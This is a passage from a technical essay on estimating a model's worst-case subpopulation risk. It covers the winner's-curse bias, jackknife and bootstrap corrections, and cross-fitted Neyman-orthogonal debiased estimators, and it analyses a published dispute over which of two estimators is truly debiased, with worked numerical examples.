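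Gordy and Juneja test this on the same 1% loss probability with 32 trials per scenario. The uncorrected estimate is 0.09 percentage points too high, and the jackknife reduces the error to −0.003 points. The jackknife also has a higher variance, which takes about 50% more scenarios to offset. Dividing the trials into 32 parts instead of two would reduce the bias slightly more but take 34 times as many scenarios, so they recommend two.

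The correction is accurate only to the extent that the bias follows the $1/m$ law. For the prompts that all fail 10% of the time, the apparent worst-tenth rate is 38.1% with five trials and 28.5% with ten, so the jackknife estimate is $2\times28.5-38.1=18.9\%$, which removes about half of the overstatement.

Another approach is to concentrate trials on scenarios whose losses may exceed the threshold. Gordy and Juneja also try running one trial in each scenario and continuing to 32 only if the first result is not far below the loss threshold. The average number of trials falls from 32 to about six, and the bias falls from 0.09 points to −0.004 points. Part of this accuracy is luck, because stopping early misses some scenarios that belong above the threshold, and in this example the resulting downward error happens to offset the upward one.

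Regression reduces the noise by pooling trials across similar cases. Risk and Ludkovski work with insurance and banking rules that concern roughly the worst 0.5% to 1% of scenarios, where only a handful of trials can be run in each scenario. They write that spreading those trials evenly leads to "disastrous estimates". They fit a Gaussian process, a flexible regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and use it to direct further trials towards the worst scenarios.

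However, pooling brings back the errors of a learned function. Zhang and colleagues note that regression on a fixed set of basis functions generally leaves a bias that no amount of simulation removes. Kernel smoothing, which averages over nearby scenarios, avoids this permanent bias. When scenarios are described by $d$ variables, with $d$ at least two, its mean squared error shrinks as the budget to the power $-4/(d+2)$. The power for plain nested simulation is $-2/3$ for any $d$, so smoothing has the slower rate when there are more than four variables. Prompts vary in far more than four ways, but pooling them could still work if a few known features, such as length or topic, explained most of the differences in failure rates. An evaluator would have to check that.

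### The worst of several groups

Cases within a group play the same role as trials of a prompt. Suppose an evaluator has 20 groups of 50 cases each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. The highest of the 20 observed error rates is 18.5% on average. Because the groups are equal in size, the highest observed rate is also the plug-in estimate of $W_{0.05}$.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The effect is large when groups are small, numerous and similar. With 500 cases per group, the highest observed rate in the example averages 12.6%. With 50 cases per group and one group whose true rate is 30%, it averages 30.1%, because that group nearly always has the highest observed rate, and its observed rate is an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

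Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for the patients whom a drug harms most. In *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes Associated with Statin Usage*, Guo, Wei and colleagues (2022) divided 17,023 patients into six groups by sex and genetic risk, using a genetic variant as a stand-in for taking statins. They found no significant effect on diabetes overall, but the estimated effect was largest in women at high genetic risk. The largest of six estimates would tend to be too high even if the groups did not differ, so they used a calibrated bootstrap to account for selecting the largest, and the effect in that group remained significant.

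### What the corrections estimate

A correction can aim at two different numbers: the true error rate of the group that the evaluator picked, or that of the group that is really worst. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two for companies that test several treatments and adopt the best. Turned round for the worst group, their identity is

$$\underbrace{\hat\mu_{\hat k}-\mu_{k^*}}_{\text{error for the worst group}}=\underbrace{\hat\mu_{\hat k}-\mu_{\hat k}}_{\text{error for the picked group}}-\underbrace{(\mu_{k^*}-\mu_{\hat k})}_{\text{cost of a wrong pick}},$$

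where $\hat k$ is the picked group, $k^*$ the worst one, $\mu$ a true rate and $\hat\mu$ a reported one. The last term is never negative. A correction that is exactly right about the picked group therefore understates the worst case whenever the evaluator might pick the wrong group.

Suppose one of the 20 groups has a true error rate of 20% and the rest have 10%. With 50 cases per group, picking the group with the highest observed rate finds the worst group only 58% of the time. The highest observed rate averages 21.8%, while the picked group's true rate averages 15.8%. On average, the highest observed rate therefore overstates the picked group's true rate by 6 points but the worst group's by less than 2.

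| Method | Average estimate, all groups at 10% | Average estimate, one group at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest observed rate | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Sample splitting | 10% | 13.8% |
| Shrinkage | about 10% | about 13% |
| Bootstrap correction | about 14% | about 18.5% |
| True worst rate | 10% | 20% |

Sample splitting uses half the cases to pick a group and the other half to estimate its error rate. The estimate is unbiased for the picked group because the noise that influenced the choice doesn't affect it. But when the choice is based on 25 cases per group, the evaluator picks the bad group only 38% of the time. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results, as in cross-fitting, makes the estimate less variable without changing its expected value.

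Shrinkage pulls every group's rate towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when more of the variation between groups looks like noise. When all the groups are alike, nearly all of the variation is noise, and the estimates correctly shrink towards 10%. A single bad group among 20 adds little to the total variation, so shrinkage treats most of its excess as noise too. The figure of 13% assumes that the evaluator knows the true spread of the rates. Berman and colleagues warn about the same excessive shrinkage for a treatment that is far better than the rest. Shrinkage is a risky default in a safety evaluation because the exceptional group is the one that matters.

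The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data, measures how far their highest rate exceeds the highest rate in the original data, and subtracts the difference from the original highest rate. It undercorrects when the groups' true rates are equal, because the observed rates differ by chance and the resampling treats those differences as real. When true rates are exactly tied, the ordinary bootstrap stays inaccurate however large the sample.

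Some variants draw fewer cases than the dataset contains, which imitates a noisier experiment and enlarges the correction. In simulations by Berman and colleagues with two treatments and up to 100 people, the variant with the smallest resamples (about seven people out of 100) often overcorrected, producing estimates below the true value. They know of no established theory for choosing the resample size.

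No method was best in all of these simulations. For estimating the truly best treatment, Berman and colleagues recommend cross-fitting when the treatments are equal, the bootstrap when the difference between them is small or moderate, and no correction when it is large. The table shows the same pattern. But following this advice requires knowing roughly how much the treatments differ, and an evaluator who knew that would have little need for a correction.

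Reporting both the highest observed rate and the split-sample estimate avoids part of this difficulty, because on average the first is at least as high as the true worst rate and the second is at most as high. The same holds for prompts, given enough of them, if the evaluator uses one set of trials to pick the worst tenth and then runs fresh trials on those prompts. In the normal example with noise of 0.10, the original trials would give 0.548 and the fresh ones 0.424, on either side of the true 0.476. A wide gap between the two numbers means the evaluator needs more trials or larger groups.

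Despite the winner's curse, an upper limit for the worst group's error rate needs no adjustment for the number of groups. The evaluator computes a one-sided 95% upper limit for each group separately and reports the highest. The truly worst group's own limit exceeds its true rate at least 95% of the time, and the highest limit is at least as high. The limit is loose. For a group with 9 errors in 50 cases (18%), it is nearly 30%. Showing that some group is worse than the rest does require an adjustment, and Guo and colleagues object that the standard adjustments are so conservative that they often miss real differences.

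## The debiased estimator, step by step

Few evaluators can run hundreds of trials per prompt or work with a handful of large groups, so most have to estimate the conditional loss by regression. They can then use the observed losses on held-out cases to correct the regression's errors. Suppose the regression predicts an average loss of 0.40 for the held-out cases it ranks as worst, but the model's actual average loss on them is 0.48. The predictions are 0.08 too low for the cases that determine the worst-case estimate, so the debiased estimator adds 0.08.

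### From the first-order error to a correction

The plug-in's first-order error is $\mathbb{E}[\tau^*(Z)(\hat\mu(Z)-\mu^*(Z))]$, the average error of $\hat\mu$ over the true worst subpopulation. An evaluator who knew this number would subtract it from the plug-in estimate, but it contains two unknown functions. In place of $\tau^*$, the evaluator uses the weight that the learned function implies,

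$$\hat\tau(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat\eta\},$$

where $\hat\eta$ is the estimated threshold and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In place of $\mu^*(Z)$, the evaluator uses the observed loss. A single 0 or 1 is a terrible estimate of one patient's conditional loss, but the correction only needs an average over many patients, and on average the two are equal.

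Writing $\ell_i$ for the observed loss of case $i$, the debiased estimate on $m$ held-out cases is

$$\widehat W_\alpha(\hat\mu)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

Cases below the threshold contribute nothing to the sum. About $\alpha m$ cases lie above it, so the correction is roughly the average gap between observed and predicted loss among those cases.

Suppose we have 1,000 held-out cases, 250 from each of the four groups with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The regression predicts 0.5 for the last group and the correct rates for the others, so the plug-in estimate of $W_{0.25}$ is 0.5. The last group contains 150 errors, but the regression predicted 125. Multiplying the 25 extra errors by $1/\alpha=4$ and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.1, so the debiased estimate is 0.6, which is the true value.

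### Influence functions and orthogonality

Li and colleagues derive this correction from the influence function of worst-case risk, which measures how the answer would change if the population contained slightly more cases of one kind. For a case with attributes $Z$ and loss $\ell$, it is

$$\psi=\Big[\eta^*+\frac1\alpha(\mu^*(Z)-\eta^*)_+-W_\alpha\Big]+\tau^*(Z)\,(\ell-\mu^*(Z)),$$

where $\eta^*$ is the true threshold. The square bracket is the effect of the case's attributes, since a population with more high-loss patients has a worse worst subpopulation. The final term is the effect of the case's own loss. An unexpectedly high loss raises the conditional loss of similar patients, which only matters if those patients belong to the worst subpopulation.

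In the four-group example, the final term for a wrong answer in the last group is $4\times(1-0.6)=1.6$. Adding one more such answer to the 1,000 cases should therefore raise $W_{0.25}$ by about 0.0016. Counting directly gives the same result, because the group's error rate rises from $150/250=0.6$ to $151/251\approx0.6016$.

The correction is the average of this final term, with the learned functions in place of the true ones. If the learned functions were exact, this average would be zero apart from chance, so adding the correction doesn't change the quantity being estimated and only matters when $\hat\mu$ is wrong.

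Statisticians call a formula Neyman orthogonal, after Jerzy Neyman, if small errors in the nuisance functions change its expected value only to second order. To check this, move both functions a small step $r$ from the truth towards their estimates, so that $\mu_r=\mu^*+r(\hat\mu-\mu^*)$ and $\tau_r=\tau^*+r(\hat\tau-\tau^*)$, and ask how fast the expected estimate changes at $r=0$. Jeong and Namkoong do this calculation for treatment effects. For model losses, the plug-in part changes at the rate

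$$\frac{d}{dr}W_\alpha(\mu_r)\Big|_{r=0}=\mathbb{E}[\tau^*(\hat\mu-\mu^*)],$$

and the correction changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dr}\mathbb{E}[\tau_r(\ell-\mu_r)]\Big|_{r=0}=\mathbb{E}[(\hat\tau-\tau^*)(\ell-\mu^*)]-\mathbb{E}[\tau^*(\hat\mu-\mu^*)].$$

The expectation containing $\hat\tau-\tau^*$ is zero because $\ell-\mu^*$ averages zero among cases with the same attributes, however we weight those attributes. The remaining term is the negative of the plug-in's rate, so the two cancel. When the learned functions are close to the truth, halving their errors should therefore cut the remaining bias to about a quarter.

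Corrections for other target quantities often have the same form, a prediction error multiplied by a weight. The weight may have no simple formula, and *Debiased Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and Fang, 2026) develops a general method for learning it from data, for example with neural networks. For worst-case risk, the weight can be computed directly from $\hat\mu$ and the threshold, so the evaluator needs to fit only one regression.

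### Observed losses set the level

The estimator becomes simpler if the evaluator uses the same threshold $\hat\eta$ in the plug-in part and in the correction. A selected case then contributes $\hat\mu-\hat\eta$ to one and $\ell-\hat\mu$ to the other. The predictions cancel, which leaves

$$\widehat W_\alpha^{\text{db}}=\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\ell_i-\hat\eta).$$

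The learned function now only selects the cases, and the observed losses determine the size of the estimate. Kallus uses this form for treatment effects. Li and colleagues compute a separate threshold for the plug-in part from the held-out cases, which makes little difference when the two thresholds are close.

If exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the held-out cases reaches the threshold, $\hat\eta$ also cancels, and the estimate is the average observed loss of the selected cases. If too few reach it, the formula makes up the shortfall with cases whose loss is $\hat\eta$. For example, suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and $\hat\eta=0.40$, and 90 of 1,000 held-out cases reach the threshold, with an average loss of 0.50. The formula gives $0.40+10\times0.09\times0.10=0.49$, which is the average loss of those 90 cases and ten more with a loss of 0.40.

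A regression whose predictions are all 0.2 too low would do no harm here, because it selects the same people as an accurate one. More generally, when the threshold selects a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, the expected value of the debiased estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau\hat\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau(\mu^*-\hat\mu)]=\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau\mu^*],$$

the true average loss of the selected subpopulation. The only bias left comes from selecting the wrong cases.

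### The cross-fitted procedure

The correction needs losses that had no part in fitting $\hat\mu$. Holding out half the data would provide them, but would leave only half for the regression and half for the estimate. Cross-fitting uses every case for both purposes, at different times:

1. Divide the evaluation data at random into $K$ folds, typically five or ten.
2. Set one fold aside and fit $\hat\mu$ on the others, by predicting losses from attributes.
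3. Choose $\hat\eta$ so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the population has predictions above it.
4. For each case in the fold set aside, compute the score $\varphi_i=\hat\eta+\frac1\alpha\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat\eta\}(\ell_i-\hat\eta)$.
5. Do the same for every other fold, and average all $n$ scores.

An easy mistake in step 3 is to set the threshold at the quantile of $\hat\mu$ over the cases that trained it. Flexible learners spread their predictions much more widely on those cases than on new ones. The random forest described earlier predicted a loss of about 0.74 for its training errors, although every case had a conditional loss of 0.30. The threshold for the worst tenth of its predictions on training cases would be 0.74 or higher. Hardly any new case would reach it, so the formula would fill nearly all the places in the worst tenth with $\hat\eta$ and give an estimate of about 0.74.

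Computing the quantile requires attributes but no losses, so Li and colleagues suggest using unlabelled cases, which are usually cheap to collect. An evaluator who has no unlabelled cases could split the training folds again and take the quantile over cases that were not used to fit the regression.

The estimate also depends somewhat on the random split. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, recommend repeating the procedure with several splits and reporting the median. In their example on hospital admissions and medical spending, estimates of one effect ranged from 3,204 to 3,486 over five splits, a difference of about 30% of the standard error. They add that large variation between splits may indicate unstable regressions.

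### The confidence interval

Because the estimate is an average of scores, its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt n$, and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Kallus computes intervals this way. The formula has no separate term for errors in $\hat\mu$ because orthogonality removes their first-order effect.

Li and colleagues write the variance of a score as a sum of two parts:

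$$\sigma_\alpha^2=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\operatorname{Var}\big((\mu^*(Z)-\eta^*)_+\big)+\operatorname{Var}\big(\tau^*(Z)(\ell-\mu^*(Z))\big).$$

One part of the variance comes from differences in conditional loss between cases, and the other from unpredictable variation in observed losses. With 0/1 losses and conditional losses spread as in the normal example, the parts are about 0.04 and 2.48 at $\alpha=0.1$. For 10,000 cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{2.52/10{,}000}\approx0.016$, and the interval is about ±0.03.

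A plug-in calculation includes only the 0.04, so its standard error would be 0.002 even with a perfect $\hat\mu$. The debiased interval is about eight times as wide because only about 1,000 cases determine the level and each contributes a 0 or a 1. The plug-in interval is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about the losses themselves. For treatment effects, Jeong and Namkoong prove that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than their version of the debiased estimator.

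The interval has the right coverage in large samples only if the regression is accurate enough. Suppose every prediction is within $\delta$ of the truth. The threshold is then also within $\delta$ of its true value, so the regression can misplace only cases whose conditional loss lies within $2\delta$ of the true threshold. The share of such cases and the error from misplacing one are both proportional to $\delta$, so the bias is proportional to $\delta^2$. For this bias to become negligible next to the sampling error, $\delta$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Kallus proves his result under this condition, and Li and colleagues require the faster rate of $n^{-1/3}$. Both conditions apply to the largest error, which is harder to control than the average error.

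### Why the correction and cross-fitting are both necessary

Cross-fitting alone leaves the bias from regularisation, because a regression that flattens the peaks of the conditional loss flattens them for new cases too.

The correction alone can make the estimate worse. If the evaluator scores that random forest on its own training cases, the forest selects only the classifier's errors, whose observed losses are all 1. The correction then raises the plug-in estimate, which was already far too high, to 1.0. The observed losses can't reveal the forest's mistake because the forest was trained on them.

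A more accurate learned function does not necessarily solve this problem. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) constructs an example in which the learned function equals the true value plus a tiny share of each case's own noise. The function's error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, much faster than the theory normally requires. Without sample splitting, the bias in the orthogonal estimate still grows relative to the standard error as the dataset grows.

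Ahrens and colleagues measure how much each ingredient contributes in a simulation based on 9,915 American households. The target is the average effect on savings of being eligible for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, and its true value is about $6,889. Regression adjustment is a plug-in estimator that averages predicted differences. Inverse weighting uses a learned probability of eligibility. The orthogonal estimator combines the two learned functions so that their first-order errors cancel. All three estimators use random forests, and the results are averages over 10,000 simulated datasets.

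| Estimator | Orthogonal | Cross-fitted | Bias ($) | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | yes | yes | 47 | 94.5% |
| Combined | yes | no | 142 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | no | yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | no | no | 644 | 81.5% |
| Inverse weighting | no | yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse weighting | no | no | 747 | 85.3% |

Orthogonality matters more than cross-fitting here, and cross-fitting does little for estimators that aren't orthogonal. The comparison even favors those estimators, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across the simulations, which nobody would know in practice.

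In another simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, cross-fitting removes nearly all the bias. The true effect is zero, and boosted trees predict the treatment from 200 variables, only six of which are informative. The formula is orthogonal both with and without cross-fitting. Without cross-fitting, the average estimate is 0.37, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contains zero. With it, the average is −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contain zero. An evaluator of worst-case risk cannot easily tell which simulation their own problem resembles, and cross-fitting requires only some extra computation.

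### Systematic error and ranking error

In the normal example, the true $W_{0.1}$ is 0.476. When $\hat\mu$ halves every deviation from the mean, the debiased estimate also averages 0.476, because this flattening preserves the ranking and the correction removes all the bias it causes. When $\hat\mu$ instead has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the debiased estimate averages 0.424, because the noise changes the ranking and the debiasing step cannot correct it.

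For small independent noise, the debiased estimate is too low by almost as much as the plug-in estimate is too high. With a noise standard deviation of 0.02, the plug-in estimate is 0.0035 too high and the debiased estimate is 0.0034 too low. At 0.05, the plug-in estimate is 0.021 too high and the debiased estimate is 0.019 too low.

To see why, consider a case whose conditional loss is a distance $d$ below the threshold, and whose prediction contains noise $\varepsilon$ larger than $d$. The case appears to exceed the threshold by $\varepsilon-d$, which raises the plug-in estimate. Its true loss falls short of the threshold by $d$, which lowers the debiased estimate. Over all distances between 0 and $\varepsilon$, both amounts average $\varepsilon/2$. Cases that noise pushes below the threshold have the same effects on the two estimates. Adding everything up gives

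$$\text{plug-in error}\approx+\frac{f(\eta^*)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]}{2\alpha},\qquad\text{debiased error}\approx-\frac{f(\eta^*)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]}{2\alpha},$$

where $f(\eta^*)$ is the density of the conditional loss at the threshold. The plug-in error is the bias that Gordy and Juneja found for averages of a few trials, with the variance of the noise in place of $\sigma^2/m$.

Averaging the two estimates would cancel most of this error, but it would also bring back half of the bias from flattening. With the halved deviations, the plug-in estimate is 0.388 and the average would be 0.432. Correcting the systematic error makes more sense, since it affects the estimate to first order and is therefore usually the larger problem.

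The correction also helps when a model performs equally well on all inputs. The tenth of inputs that the regression selects then has the same true average loss as any other tenth, however noisy the regression is, so the debiased estimate is right on average.

### From treatment effects to model evaluation

Neyman introduced orthogonal scores in 1959, and statisticians were splitting samples in related problems by the late 1970s. Chernozhukov and colleagues combined the two into a general method that works with random forests, neural networks and most other learners. In their leading example, an economist wants to estimate the effect of a policy on an outcome and uses machine learning to account for many other variables. Error in the learned effect of those variables carries over into a plug-in estimate. For the orthogonal estimate, the economist also trains a model to predict the policy from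 those variables. The remaining bias then depends on the product of the two prediction errors, so two errors of 0.1 matter about as much as one of 0.01.

Jeong and Namkoong extended the method to worst-case treatment effects. The existing theory covered targets defined by equations between averages, but a worst-case effect involves a minimum over thresholds, so they needed a new proof. Their correction also weights each prediction error by the inverse probability of the treatment the person received. A model evaluator, who observes every loss, can omit these weights.

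One application of the estimator used a survey experiment that asked some people whether the government spends too much on "welfare" and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The effect of the wording could vary with 22 characteristics, including political views, education and attitudes towards Black people. Although the estimated conditional effects differed by a factor of up to 25 between learners, the worst-case estimates were similar across learners and changed little between samples of 5,000 and 20,000 people. The wording had a significant effect even in the worst-case subpopulation of 20%.

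We would expect this stability if the learners disagree about the size of the effects but roughly agree on who has the smallest ones. An average over a fifth of the sample is also steadier than an estimate for one kind of person. But the learners could agree and still be wrong, because they could all overlook the same group. Jeong and Namkoong focus on the corrected estimator, so the study doesn't show how much of the stability is due to the correction. They expect their estimates to become unstable too when $\alpha$ is very small.

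In 2021, Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the correction to model evaluation, replacing the treatment effect with the observed loss of a fixed model. Their estimator uses one threshold throughout, and it reduces to the simplified formula above when all the variables that define subpopulations can shift. Li and colleagues, who later added their own correction, dispute that an estimator is debiased if it treats the threshold as a separate nuisance parameter.

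## The dispute over which published estimator is debiased

The two published estimators for model evaluation add the same correction to the plug-in estimate but set the threshold differently. Subbaswamy and colleagues learn it from the other folds and keep it fixed, while Li and colleagues choose it again on the fold they are evaluating. Li and colleagues argue that the earlier estimator is not debiased. A short calculation shows that it is, although its published proof contains mistakes. If it were not debiased, an evaluator using it could report a narrow confidence interval around a number with a first-order bias.

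### The two formulas

Suppose the evaluator has fitted $\hat\mu$ and a threshold $\hat\eta$ on the training folds. On a held-out fold of $m$ cases, both estimators use the correction

$$C=\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)).$$

Subbaswamy and colleagues add it to the dual formula at the fixed threshold, and Li and colleagues add it to the minimum over all thresholds:

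$$\widehat W^{\text{fixed}}=\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\hat\eta)_+ + C,$$

$$\widehat W^{\text{refit}}=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\}+C.$$

The fixed-threshold estimate is never lower than the estimate that minimizes over thresholds, because a minimum can't exceed the value at any particular threshold. The gap is usually tiny. In the normal example with $\alpha=0.1$, 10,000 cases in ten folds and an exact $\hat\mu$, the threshold from the other 9,000 cases typically differs from the fold's own best threshold by about 0.006. The two estimates then differ by about 0.0003, far less than their standard error of 0.016.

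Subbaswamy and colleagues had a reason to learn the threshold beforehand. Their framework also covers shifts in which some attributes keep their distribution, and the threshold is then a function of those attributes rather than a single number. The dispute arises even in the simpler case, where every attribute may shift.

### The objection

In the approach of Li and colleagues, the nuisance functions are the conditional loss $\mu$ and the weight $\tau$ that marks the worst subpopulation, and the minimization determines $\eta$. If the evaluator instead learns $\eta$ beforehand, it becomes another nuisance, and the expected estimate must also be insensitive to errors in it. The fixed-threshold formula corrects for errors in $\hat\mu$ but not in $\hat\eta$. Li and colleagues conclude that the fixed-threshold estimator "does not appear debiased" and that the theorem about its large-sample behaviour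 is wrong. They add that Jeong and Namkoong, whose work both groups build on, never treat the threshold as a separate nuisance.

Their complaint about Danskin's theorem is more specific: Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a theorem about minima to differentiate a formula that contains no minimum.

This objection is correct that an estimator with a learned threshold must tolerate small errors in that threshold. But the estimator needs an extra correction only if those errors have a first-order effect.

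### Checking the derivatives

For any candidate functions $\mu$ and $\eta$, the expected value of the fixed-threshold estimate is

$$V(\mu,\eta)=\eta+\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[(\mu-\eta)_+]+\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\mu\ge\eta\}(\mu^*-\mu)\big].$$

To isolate the threshold, set $\mu=\mu^*$. The last term is then zero whatever the threshold, and the rest has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\eta}=1-\frac{P(\mu^*\ge\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

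Raising the threshold by a small amount adds that amount to the estimate, but it also reduces the excess of every case above the threshold. When the threshold equals the true quantile, a fraction $\alpha$ of cases lies above it, so the two effects cancel. The derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore zero, and the threshold needs no separate correction.

In the normal example, a threshold that is 0.02 too high raises the estimate by 0.0032, and one that is 0.01 too high raises it by 0.0008. By comparison, predictions that are 0.02 too high for everyone raise the plug-in estimate by 0.02.

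For errors in the conditional loss, keep the true threshold $\eta^*$ and let $\mu_r=\mu^*+r(\hat\mu-\mu^*)$. At $r=0$ the plug-in part changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}[\tau^*(\hat\mu-\mu^*)]$, as before. The correction part equals

$$-\frac r\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\mu_r\ge\eta^*\}(\hat\mu-\mu^*)\big],$$

and its rate at $r=0$ is $-\mathbb{E}[\tau^*(\hat\mu-\mu^*)]$. The sum is zero, so the estimator is Neyman orthogonal in both of its nuisances.

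Li and colleagues are therefore right that Danskin's theorem doesn't apply, but ordinary differentiation gives the same result. Both estimators depend on the dual formula being flat at its minimum. Because of this flatness, the evaluator can ignore how the best threshold moves with $\hat\mu$ when the threshold is refitted, and a small error in $\hat\eta$ has little effect on the estimate when the threshold is fixed.

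The calculation assumes that no large block of cases sits exactly at the threshold. In the example of four equal groups with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the threshold at $\alpha=0.4$ falls on the whole third group. Fixing the threshold at 0.32 instead of 0.30 then raises the estimate by 0.0075, and doubling the threshold error doubles the increase. Refitting the threshold does not solve the problem. If the predictions for the top two groups are both too high by $b$, the plug-in part is also too high by $b$. The correction covers half the population instead of 40%, so it subtracts $1.25b$ and leaves a first-order error of $-0.25b$.

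Both groups rule out such ties by assuming a positive density at the threshold. For discrete attributes, Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a little random noise to the predictions. Noise between 0 and $\epsilon$ changes the target by at most $\epsilon$, and they set $\epsilon$ to 0.00001 in their hospital data.

### How large the remaining bias can be

A zero derivative only guarantees that sufficiently small errors do little harm. To see how small they must be, write $G(\eta)=\eta+\mathbb{E}[(\mu^*-\eta)_+]/\alpha$ for the dual formula with the true conditional loss. Because the predictions cancel above a fixed threshold, the bias splits exactly into two parts:

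$$V(\hat\mu,\hat\eta)-W_\alpha=\underbrace{G(\hat\eta)-G(\eta^*)}_{\text{cost of a wrong threshold}}-\underbrace{\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}\big[|\mu^*-\hat\eta|\,\mathbf 1\{\text{wrong side}\}\big]}_{\text{cost of misselection}}.$$

A case is misselected if its prediction and its true conditional loss fall on opposite sides of $\hat\eta$. Misselection can only lower the estimate, while a wrong threshold can only raise it.

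Suppose the density of the conditional loss near the threshold is at most $M$. The slope of $G$ is zero at $\eta^*$ and grows at a rate of at most $M/\alpha$, so the threshold cost is at most $M(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^2/(2\alpha)$. If every prediction is within $\delta$ of the truth, only cases within $\delta$ of $\hat\eta$ can land on the wrong side. They make up a share of at most $2M\delta$, and each contributes at most $\delta$ before the division by $\alpha$. Together,

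$$-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\alpha}\;\le\;V(\hat\mu,\hat\eta)-W_\alpha\;\le\;\frac{M(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^2}{2\alpha}.$$

In the normal example with $\delta=0.01$ and a threshold error of the same size, $M$ is about 2.3. The bias then lies between −0.0046 and +0.0012, whereas the plug-in could be off by 0.01.

With $\delta=0.05$ the lower limit is about −0.19, which is worse than the plug-in's worst possible result. This is a worst case, but it shows that a second-order error can still be large when $\alpha$ is small and the regression is rough.

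One can also use the theorem of Li and colleagues to defend the estimator they criticise. They assume that the learned threshold is within $n^{-1/3}$ of the true quantile of $\hat\mu$. The gap between the two formulas is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, so it shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/3}$ and is negligible next to a standard error of order $n^{-1/2}$. Both estimators therefore have the same large-sample distribution under their assumptions. The influence functions in the two papers are identical when every attribute may shift.

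Kallus proves the matching result for treatment effects, treating the threshold as a nuisance. The estimator is orthogonal to all four of its nuisances: the conditional effect, its quantile, a regression for outcomes and the probability of treatment. If the evaluator observes every loss, the treatment terms drop out and Kallus's formula becomes the fixed-threshold formula with the signs reversed. Kallus notes that it is unclear how to debias the threshold itself, because no equation between averages of the potential outcomes and covariates defines it. The flatness of the dual formula makes that unnecessary, since only the tail average has to be accurate.

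### The mistakes in the written proof

The proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues has another problem besides its citation of Danskin's theorem. They list two nuisances, $\mu$ and $\eta$, which together determine the selection indicator. The indicator is 1 if $\mu$ exceeds $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. Yet when they move the nuisances from their true values towards their estimates, they move the indicator along a straight line as well.

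For a case with a conditional loss of 0.40, a prediction of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45, the indicator should stay at 0 for the first half of the path and then jump to 1. In the proof, it rises steadily and equals 0.25 a quarter of the way along, a value that no pair of $\mu$ and $\eta$ could produce.

Li and colleagues also move their weight $\tau$ along a straight line, which is valid because they treat it as a separate nuisance. Treating the indicator as a third nuisance would likewise repair the earlier proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues, because the derivative they wrote down at the truth would then be correct. The term this adds averages zero because observed losses equal the conditional loss on average, whichever cases the evaluator selects.

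There is a slip in the critics' proof too. Along their path, the derivative of the expected estimate should include the term

$$-2r\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat\tau-\tau^*)(\hat\mu-\mu^*)],$$

which Li and colleagues leave out. It is a product of two errors, and their assumptions are strong enough to make it negligible, so their theorem survives. Neither set of mistakes changes which estimator is debiased.

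### How accurate the regression must be

Both model-evaluation papers, like Jeong and Namkoong, require the largest error in $\hat\mu$ to shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$, where Kallus requires only $n^{-1/4}$.

The stricter condition comes from a loose step in both model-evaluation proofs. They bound the bias by the largest prediction error times the fraction of cases wrongly selected. For that fraction they use a bound of order $n^{-1/6}$ from Jeong and Namkoong, so the prediction error must shrink at rate $n^{-1/3}$ for the product to reach $n^{-1/2}$. But when the density is bounded, the fraction is at most proportional to the largest prediction error. The bias is then at most proportional to the square of that error, so a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ is enough.

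The difference matters most when there are many attributes. With ten attributes, the smoothness theory that Kallus cites requires the conditional loss to have more than ten derivatives for a rate of $n^{-1/3}$ and more than five for $n^{-1/4}$.

An evaluator can't observe the largest error over every combination of attributes, and a small root-mean-square error is a weaker guarantee because the errors may be concentrated around the threshold. Kallus shows that a root-mean-square error of $r$ can produce a threshold error of order $r^{2/3}$. The resulting bias is of the order of the threshold error squared, $r^{4/3}$, and so is the error from misselection. To keep both below the standard error, $r$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$.

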